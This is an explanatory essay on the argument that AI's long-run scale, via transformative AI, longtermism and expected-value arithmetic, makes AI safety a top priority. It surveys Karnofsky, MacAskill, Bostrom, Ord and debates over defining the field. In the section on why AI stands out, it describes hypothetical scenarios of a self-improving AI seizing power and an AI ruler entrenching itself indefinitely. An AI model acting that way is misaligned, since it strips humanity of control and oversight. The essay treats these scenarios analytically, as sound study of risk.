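# The long-run scale of AI as the main argument for prioritising AI safety

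## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some people want governments, companies and donors to treat it as one of the world's most important problems, and many of them base their case more on AI's long-run scale than on its present footprint. Long-run scale means the size and duration of the effects AI could eventually have, including effects on people not yet born. AI's present footprint is what people can measure now, such as money, electricity, jobs and recorded harms.

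In plain words, the claim is that AI could turn out to be the most consequential thing people ever build, that the consequences could last a very long time and could be terrible, and that this is the main reason to give AI safety priority. It rests on seven premises:

1. Machines can match human intelligence.
2. They can exceed it.
3. Machines that capable would change the world on the scale of the greatest past transitions, such as the arrival of farming or of industry.
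4. The change could last.
5. It could go very badly.
6. Work now can alter the odds.
7. Long-run effects should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

Premise 7 is a moral claim; the others are mostly about facts. Because premises 4 and 5 use the word "could", a one-in-a-million chance is enough to make them true as written. They are therefore easy to accept, but they add little to the argument until someone puts a probability on them. The probabilities also multiply. Someone who gives each of the first three premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gives the three together about a 51% chance, and must still multiply that by the chances that the change lasts, goes badly and can be influenced by anything people do today.

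Critics get off at different points, and some people reach the same conclusion with fewer premises.

| Position | What its holders do with the premises |
|---|---|
| The stakes for people now alive are enough | Think 4 and 7 unnecessary |
| Present harms should come first | Deny 7 or doubt 6; many also doubt 1 to 3 |
| AI is an ordinary technology | Deny 3, at least at the speed that would make it an emergency, and often 2 |
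| Intelligence needs a living brain | Deny 1 |
| Intelligence has a ceiling near the human level | Accept 1, deny 2 |
| Nobody can steer the far future | Deny 6, and sometimes 4 |
| Vast but uncertain stakes should not set priorities | Deny 7, or limit how far it reaches |

Positions on AI risk often give weight to both urgent and existential risks. A 2025 analysis published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, but adds that policymakers still need to understand the existential ones.

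### What counts as transformative

The comparison with farming and industry in premise 3 is usually expressed through the term "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, prepared to make AI risk a major priority. He began by asking whether a development in AI could compare with the most significant developments in history, a question he thought worth asking of any cause. He expected the answer to be no for most causes but was less sure about AI, because the transitions to farming and industry both seemed to come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people had produced by applying their intelligence.

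His first definition is rough. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The second is more detailed, and a system or technology qualifies if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that can do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
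- AI systems that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky granted that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, the jobs test concerns what systems can do, so a system could pass it while law or custom kept most employers from using it, and the world would change little.

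Two related terms describe ability alone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans in virtually all domains of interest. Karnofsky expected that anything meeting either description would probably also count as transformative. But a transformative system need not meet either one. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did and still be very bad at most of what people do. The argument therefore depends less on premises 1 and 2, since someone who thinks no machine will ever match the whole human mind can still accept that narrower machines might transform the world.

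Karnofsky also estimated, with moderate confidence, at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Timing mattered even though he was writing for a funder looking for the largest imaginable effects. He wrote that without his view of the timing, AI would probably have remained a focus area but would not have ranked so high.

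### Expected value and the three tests

A 10% chance can justify a major priority only if people weigh outcomes by their probability. The usual way to do this is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100 lives. The second has a 1% chance of saving 50,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The second programme's expected value is 0.01 × 50,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 500 lives, five times that of the first, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

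Karnofsky's employer called this attitude "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. The arithmetic becomes more extreme with larger numbers, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future are large enough to outweigh almost any ordinary benefit. One of the deepest disagreements in the debate is over whether that is a reason to follow the arithmetic or to distrust it.

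Size alone does not tell a donor where to give. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, compares causes by three tests. Scale (Karnofsky calls it importance) is how many people a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already go into it. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. The tests fit together as a product:

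good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three factors are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness, and the middle terms cancel when the factors are multiplied. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars doubles the resources of a field that has one million but adds only 0.01% to those of a field that has ten billion.

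Seen this way, nearly all of the seven premises bear on scale. Premise 6 (work now can alter the odds) is about tractability, and none is about neglectedness, so somebody who accepts all seven could still decide to give the next dollar to another cause. The field has also become less neglected, at least by one crude measure. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by subject. Safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300), as the conferences themselves nearly tripled in size. Paper counts don't measure funding, and much of this work has no direct link to the far future, but a donor can no longer assume that the field is nearly empty.

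### Existential catastrophe and longtermism

"Very badly" in premise 5 usually means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or an equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Permanence distinguishes it from other disasters. For example, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived under it, while a war that killed half of humanity would not be one as long as the survivors rebuilt.

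Premise 7 comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017. Longtermists usually argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be far more of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go. Strong longtermism is a more demanding view, on which effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. A longtermist can rank the far future alongside global poverty and divide her money between them, but that division is much harder to justify under strong longtermism.

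Premise 7 requires only the milder view, though arguments about AI often confuse it with strong longtermism. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the belief that AI safety researchers are all committed to strong longtermism as one of the oversimplified stories that persist because the camps do not talk to each other. People can also fear an existential catastrophe without being longtermists, because it would be a catastrophe for everyone alive at the time.

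### What "AI safety" covers

There is rough agreement on what kinds of work count as AI safety. *Artificial Intelligence* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a review of research to which philosophers can contribute, covers efforts to give AI systems human values, scalable oversight (supervising systems that are more capable than their designers), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and corrigibility (building systems that accept correction or shutdown). Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, filter harmful material out of training data or draft rules for governments.

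Researchers disagree about what unites work on AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three answers. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts the field to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing how likely each one is.

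The history of the term "AI safety" supports the catastrophic reading. For years, according to Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the only people who used the phrase were a small group worried about largely theoretical catastrophes. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, dates a deliberate broadening to around 2015, when people worried about extinction began to include problems such as crashing self-driving cars. He sees this as a bid for legitimacy. He says the term is now shorthand for existential safety again, though it also covers a larger set of concerns.

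Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two arguments for the broad reading. First, it explains why the work belongs together. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, and a definition of the field that includes only one of them hides this common cause. Second, they argue that a research community that ranks projects by how much harm each would prevent would prevent more harm than one that looks only at catastrophes, because the narrower community would automatically sideline useful projects and experts.

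This practical argument is nearly true by construction, because a field that correctly ranks projects by harm prevented will prevent the most harm. But nobody has such a ranking, and a defender of the narrow definition can reply that disasters that have not happened yet will be neglected in favour of visible harms unless some group is responsible for preventing them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that if work on catastrophic risk turns out to prevent more harm than other work, the broad community should put it first, though they suspect that it will not. The broad definition therefore leaves priority open, and long-run scale, if the premises hold, is a reason to favour work on catastrophic risk over the rest of the field.

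Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also want a broad definition, mainly because they think tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the predictions to resist safety measures. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks these addressed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers in data, and the rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on corrigibility and on agents that modify their own code. The result partly reflects their search terms, since any machine-learning paper with a word like "robust" in its title, abstract or keywords entered the initial pool. They also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review is good evidence that a large body of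 ordinary safety engineering exists, but weaker evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers care about.

Both sides may be stretching the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the older discipline of safety science, in which a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Including systemic injustice or existential risk expands that definition. They point out that discussions of existential risk cover not only extinction, which might count as harm to health, but also the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. They don't take a position on whether the expansion is progress.

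Silva and Oduro think the problem is who draws the boundary, because the prevailing definition determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They report that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none make it central. That result is partly due to their method, which assigned each paper to exactly one class and defined research on discrimination as ethics. But other data also show a separation between safety and ethics research. *Bridging the Gap* classed 95.4% of 3,555 safety and ethics papers as disengaged from the other field, though many were presumably narrow technical papers with no reason to mention it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a similar divide in a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers.

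Governments have also had to choose which AI risks to prioritise. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would focus on "the most serious risks" and not on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling elsewhere. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). That is hard to reconcile with a 2024 government document, quoted by Fearnley and Habli, that counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. Critics quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* saw a shift from safety to national security. Kyle still acknowledged the worry behind the long-run argument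 in his letter, writing that some risks might come from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.

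## The case that AI could be the most important technology ever built

Many people who expect AI to matter more than any earlier invention start from a theory about economic history. Karnofsky summarises it in *The "most important century" blog post series*, which argues that this century could be the most important ever for humanity, because AI could speed up science and technology and bring a deeply unfamiliar future much sooner than most people imagine. The theory mainly supports premise 3, that machines as capable as people would change the world as much as farming or industry did.

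### Where past revolutions came from

According to this theory, growth led to more growth for most of history because people had ideas about how to get more food, the extra food kept more people alive, and the extra people had more ideas. In Karnofsky's toy example, eight people have one idea each, and every idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5. Together they multiply it by 1.5⁸, or about 26, so a group with food for 8 people now has food for 205, who then have 205 ideas.

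Karnofsky thinks the loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer rather than more numerous. (The date is rough, since the world's population kept growing fast well into the 20th century.) AI could restore the loop, because a richer society could build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and make society richer still. He points out that in standard models of economic growth, a technology that fully automated innovation would make productivity infinite this century. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as showing that nothing in the models would stop the acceleration.

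*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a similar account of the two great transitions. Ploughs and other farming tools let people grow far more food per person, which made the first cities possible and freed some people to work on metal, writing and government. The steam engine later raised productivity again, and railways, cheap goods and a mass move to the towns followed. The article calls this one popular explanation among several, but says that in all of them, society has only ever progressed as fast as human beings could produce new ideas and put them into practice.

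### Workers that are software

80,000 Hours bases a five-step argument on that limit. AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields, this could set off the next transformation of society, and the transformation could be extremely fast. It would then raise major problems, some of them existential, and work on those problems is tractable but neglected. Neglectedness is not among the seven premises. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI.

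Its example for the first step is the cash machine. Cash machines did not put every bank teller out of work, because tellers had other tasks to move to. But if a machine could also run the bank's computer systems, help set its strategy and give each customer financial advice, all for less than the staff cost, it's unclear why the bank would keep its staff. It's also unclear which other employer would want them if the same machine could do equivalent work for research laboratories, newspapers and governments.

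People who think AI could be the most important technology ever built put it in a different class from electricity or the internet. Those technologies made each scientist or engineer more productive, but people still had to raise and train each new one. An AI that could do the whole job would add to the number of scientists and engineers. 80,000 Hours thinks it might be feasible to run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI engineer at once, a range so wide that it mainly shows how little is known about the number. The copies could read in minutes what would take a person hours, and developers could quickly turn some of them into specialists.

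In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky makes the point by imagining a machine that instantly clones people, with little mention of computers. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the last hundred years. He suggests that with such a machine it could double every year or even every month until it hit some limit, and he repeats the passage in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*.

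In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky describes an AI narrower than a copy of a person, which he calls PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could be a single system or many systems that together do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He thinks developers might build it gradually, by training some systems to write papers, others to design experiments or judge the results, and "manager" systems to divide up the work.

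AI of this kind could also speed up the development of other technologies that might rival it in importance. In 2016 Karnofsky listed other developments that could transform the world, including very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and the ability to modify the human body and brain. He thought that surprisingly fast progress in AI could lead to surprisingly fast progress in almost any of them. If so, part of the impact of whatever AI helped to invent would be attributable to AI. This applies only to AI that can do a large share of the inventing, not to a system that drafts emails.

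### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask whether AI could bring about a hundred years of technological progress, at the pace of the last century, within ten years. They think this is more likely than not, provided that developers keep scaling AI up and nobody agrees to slow down.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the fact that human research effort grows by only about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many equally able AI researchers each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this underestimates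 the growth in AI research effort, because developers could use some of the gains to build smarter models instead of running more copies.

They describe AI effort as growing about 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Measured by doubling time, the ratio is only roughly 80, since human effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort about every 11 weeks.

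Fast growth from a tiny base changes little, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument starts at what they call parity, the point where AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. They expect parity within two decades and possibly much sooner. In their example, there are initially 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert, alongside about ten million human researchers. The AI researchers would outnumber the humans after about 17 months if their number grew 25-fold a year, or after just under three years if it grew fivefold a year.

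Making progress ten times faster takes much more than ten times the effort, because research has diminishing returns of two kinds. The easier discoveries tend to come first, so later ones take more effort (economists call this "fishing out"). And a thousand people working on a problem at the same time achieve less than a thousand times what one person would, because they duplicate each other's work ("stepping on toes"). MacAskill and Moorhouse model both effects and find that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. They round this up to 1,000 and then multiply by ten, in case a shortage of experiments and equipment slows progress.

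| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort now | 4% | about 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century in a decade | about twofold | 600-fold or more |
| Needed with the allowance for experiments and equipment | about 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort after parity, conservative scenario | fivefold | about 10 million-fold |
| AI research effort after parity, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

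In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity, and AI does not start a self-sustaining feedback loop of improvements to its own software. MacAskill and Moorhouse give such a loop roughly even odds. Even under these assumptions, their model produces more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. Their closing discussion puts the low end at ten billion-fold, which doesn't match the ten million in their scenario, but either number is far above what their argument requires.

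The margin is wide enough that the argument would still hold if the growth rates were moderately wrong. It depends much more on whether AI reaches parity, and on whether extra thinking can make up for shortages of everything else research needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that drug trials and particle physics can't speed up as much as mathematics. They reply that the faster fields alone could produce a century's worth of progress, that researchers with almost unlimited time to think would learn more from each experiment, and that simulations could replace some experiments. These are reasonable points, but the factor of ten is an assumption, and economists who think bottlenecks are severe would want a much larger factor.

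They also illustrate such a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, as saying that a decision made in 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

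The thought experiment shows why people would need to prepare even if AI only sped up science. They would still think, argue and learn at the old speed, and elections would still come round every few years, so the acceleration would be like living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This answers an objection that Karnofsky states in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, that faster science would just bring the same future sooner and leave nothing special to prepare for. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the objection would hold if everything sped up equally.

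### What the trends would do to the price of AI work

A report from Google DeepMind reaches a more modest conclusion from similar trends. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI* (the second abbreviation stands for artificial superintelligence), estimate the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They multiply three annual rates:

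- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar.
- Spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold.
- Better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computation, which is equivalent to having three times as much hardware.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

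Investment can't grow 2.5-fold a year forever, so the paper also estimates progress without that growth. Hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, which together make a 4.5-fold improvement. The paper rounds this down to four, so the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work would fall by three-quarters each year. Over ten years, it would fall by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten.

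The answer depends heavily on the rate. If costs fell threefold a year, the same work would cost about $17,000 after ten years, and if they fell fivefold it would cost about $100. Genewein and colleagues warn that each of their three factors is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound, so the true overall rate could be much higher or lower than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold rate, which measures something slightly different, would give a total nearly 10,000 times larger over a decade than a tenfold rate would.

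The authors also caution that more advanced systems might need far more computation than today's, and that much useful work might require those systems. In contests such as cyber-defence, attackers and defenders might both respond to cheaper computing by using more of it. Companies might also spend much of the new computing power on research instead of on serving customers. The authors think progress under current methods could reach its limits by the end of the decade, and that AGI could be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet.

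They still think some version of the price fall is highly plausible, even if their estimates are off by some orders of magnitude or the trends last only five more years. It also requires no new abilities. In one of their examples, a 500,000-line program was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks with AI. If anyone could order work like that for a few dollars, there would be a lot more of it. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with the factories that made goods cheap and standard.

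This claim is easier to defend than a century of progress in a decade, but it supports weaker conclusions. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how effective compute turns into new abilities. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, then tenfold annual growth produces only steady progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument faces this problem before parity. After parity they can largely avoid it, because extra computing power could run more copies of researchers that are already good enough.

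### Why today's uses might be a poor guide

The price calculation gives one reason to think that AI is more important than its current use suggests. Some of the most impressive things AI can do are still expensive, so few people use it to do them, and they would barely show up in a survey of current uses.

Karnofsky gives a different reason, which would hold even if prices never changed. In his account of PASTA, the loop of ideas and resources doesn't apply to today's computers because they can't do everything needed to have new ideas and make more of themselves efficiently. They help with innovation, but people remain the bottleneck, and the number of people grows slowly. The large effects would come only once AI could do nearly all of the work. Until then, AI might look like a useful product with a modest effect on growth, and someone who projected that effect forward would miss the change.

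The weakness of this reasoning is that it makes the claim hard to test in advance. Believers expect modest effects today, but so would anyone who thought AI would never transform anything. The lack of a boom so far is therefore only slight evidence against the claim, and it can't be evidence for it.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky says the weakest part of his case is the possibility that AI might automate 99% of research while the last 1%, such as running experiments or getting regulators' approval, holds everything else back. He concedes that he has not shown in detail how AI could get past such bottlenecks, but he replies that automating a few activities might be enough. AI that could design and build better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots and space probes might set off explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power, even if the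 rest of the economy went on much as before.

### How much weight the historical analogy can bear

Karnofsky counts two comparable transitions in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, and concludes that nobody should dismiss a third as unprecedented or impossible. Two cases are enough to support that conclusion, but not to establish what causes such transitions, particularly as he picked them because they changed the world. Testing the theory would also require looking at inventions that raised output or spread ideas without setting off anything similar. The two cases are also poor precedents for speed, because both transitions took centuries or longer. The expectation that AI would change the world faster rests mostly on the argument about copying.

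The claim about this particular century needs even more support. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky gave more than a 10% chance of something like PASTA by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He gave at least a 50% chance that, if it arrived, humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Using the 2100 figure for PASTA, multiplying the three probabilities gives at least a 1 in 6 chance that all three hold.

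He then gave reasons to think those numbers are too high. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He replied that this century is visibly unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. Even after some such adjustments, he got a starting figure of about 1 in 1,000. That is roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so evidence about AI has to make up much of the difference.

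A report by Open Philanthropy, where he was then co-chief executive, is closer to his view. It put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, using almost no information about AI beyond how long people have tried to build AGI and how much effort they have put in. The reasoning is that the field is only about as old as a human lifetime, so its past failures are weak evidence of whether the task takes decades or millennia.

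Economic growth is a harder problem for him. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, and when he wrote there was no sign that AI was speeding it up. He calls this a reasonable objection and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. He answers that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years. One model that projects this acceleration forward reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warns against putting much weight on it.

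Projections of this kind have a poor record. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled, and predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics who assume that growth will level off have done little better. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the US figure at about 92% and still rising. They also cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse include falling returns in their model, but a forecast that only extends an exponential curve does not account for them.

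Fisher and Severini conclude that people who say AI will inevitably transform society need a very strong argument. Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours make the weaker claim that it plausibly could, so they have less to prove, but they still have to show that AI is unlike the many technologies that disappointed. 80,000 Hours itself names some of these, including cryptocurrency, fusion and quantum computing. It treats AI as an exception because AI could compete with general human intelligence. A critic who doubts premises 1 and 2 will see that as another big promise about a new technology.

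Past forecasts of human-level AI have failed. According to a review that Karnofsky cites, expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts talked about human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. In 2016 Karnofsky argued that researchers' claims deserve some discount because researchers are likely to be overenthusiastic about their own field, but that the history of failed forecasts gives little reason to discount them further. One period of overconfidence is weak evidence that the field is habitually overconfident, but he also admitted there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the forecasts made during it.

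## The case from the size of the future

The longtermist argument is about how many people would be affected if AI changed the world as much as the argument from economic history suggests it could. Most of those people may not have been born yet. The longtermist argument is the main support for premise 7, that long-run effects should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

### How many people could still be to come

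*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) begins with several estimates of how long humanity might last. Recorded history goes back about 5,000 years. By most estimates, the average mammal species lasts between half a million and six million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, turn the last of these figures into an expected number of people. They assume only a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the whole billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the sum is:

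0.001 × 10⁷ centuries × 10¹⁰ people per century = 10¹⁴ people

That is 100 trillion people, or more than 10,000 for every person alive today. This figure leaves out everyone who would live if humanity lasted less than a billion years. They think it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9% sure that humanity won't last that long. But even a 0.1% chance is a stronger assumption than it looks. If the risk of extinction were the same in every century, it would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Otherwise, there would have to be a small chance that humanity one day becomes almost completely safe. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that calculations of this kind neglect the risks of later centuries.

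The numbers grow enormously if people settle space, or if computers can run conscious minds that matter as much as human ones. Greaves and MacAskill take these estimates from earlier work:

| Where civilisation lives | Future lives, biological people only | Future lives, with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenarios dominate any average across the table. Someone who gives biological humans a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way must expect at least 10³² future people, whatever she thinks about the other rows. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. Because many readers will distrust a conclusion that depends on remote chances of settling the galaxy, they also test their argument on two smaller numbers. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion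 chance of settling the Solar System. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years and digital minds never exist.

This matters for today's decisions only if a future life counts for as much as a present one. Greaves and colleagues ask readers to choose between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people a hundred years from now. They think one should clearly save the two. Economists value future money less than present money largely because they expect people to be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good, but pain does not become less bad in the same way.

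### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would prevent the rest of human history.

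Bostrom puts numbers on Parfit's point in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for a billion years, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, which is one part in 100 million:

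10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Bostrom estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if everything goes well. On that estimate, reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly make no difference. Greaves and colleagues use 10¹⁴, which already allows for a 99.9% chance that humanity falls short of its potential, so the same reduction is worth a million lives.

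Bostrom also gives a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, which assumes that most future minds run on computers. He says that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying his inputs gives 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which supporters can take as a sign that the argument is robust and critics as a sign that it is flawed.

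Nick Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He thinks it should guide anyone who wants to help humanity as a whole, though he doesn't regard it as absolute, since people have other moral aims.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that such a person should care far more about safety than speed. He estimates that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even without digital minds. But galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is only 1% of a billion. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Applied to AI, this favours caution whenever caution and speed conflict. Bostrom makes an exception for people who hold a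 person-affecting view, on which only those who exist or will exist anyway count. They have to give speed more weight, because people alive today may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### Why AI stands out

This arithmetic is not specific to AI, and Bostrom's calculation applies equally to asteroids. To argue from the size of the future to prioritising AI safety, longtermists need a reason to think that the effects of work on AI would last. The effects of most actions become impossible to predict after a few decades, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that short-term effects may then be the ones that matter.

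Greaves and colleagues answer that some conditions tend to continue once they begin. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about unpredictably but stays put if it drops into a hole. Extinction is one such condition, so anyone who makes it less likely has a lasting effect without having to predict what happens in the year 3000.

Advanced AI could bring the world into several states that would be hard to leave. In one scenario that Greaves and MacAskill describe, an AI system improves itself until it is superintelligent, then seizes power because resources and survival help it achieve whatever goals it has. In another, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence first, uses it to dominate the world, and eventually hands power to an AI system with the leader's goals. An AI ruler could copy itself and would not age, so it might stay in power for as long as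 civilisation lasted.

A future under such a ruler might contain as many minds as a good one, because almost any large project needs resources and workers. The ruler's goals would largely determine how well those minds lived. This makes AI relevant even to people who don't think extinction would be especially bad. Greaves and colleagues argue that those people should still be strong longtermists, because they can try to improve the values that powerful AI systems end up with.

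Bostrom classes these outcomes as "flawed realisation", in which humanity develops nearly all the technology it ever could but in a way that is terrible and beyond repair. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so AI successors would not automatically count as a catastrophe. For him, that depends on whether they would have the qualities that people have reason to value.

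Toby Ord makes the case for a general audience in his book *The Precipice* (2020), which argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to handle it. He estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, but only about a one in 10,000 chance of one from natural disasters this century, so on his estimates nearly all the danger comes from human activity. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he says he focuses on an AI system seizing control of the future because he finds it "the most plausible existential risk from AI". He also warns that the people who build such a system might be trying to win a war or make a profit rather than give it human values.

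Greaves and MacAskill try to compare AI with other causes in terms of money. As a benchmark they use insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They count only the short-term benefits of the nets. For the other causes, they calculate how many lives $100 would save or add in expectation, depending on how many future people there are:

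| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future people | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

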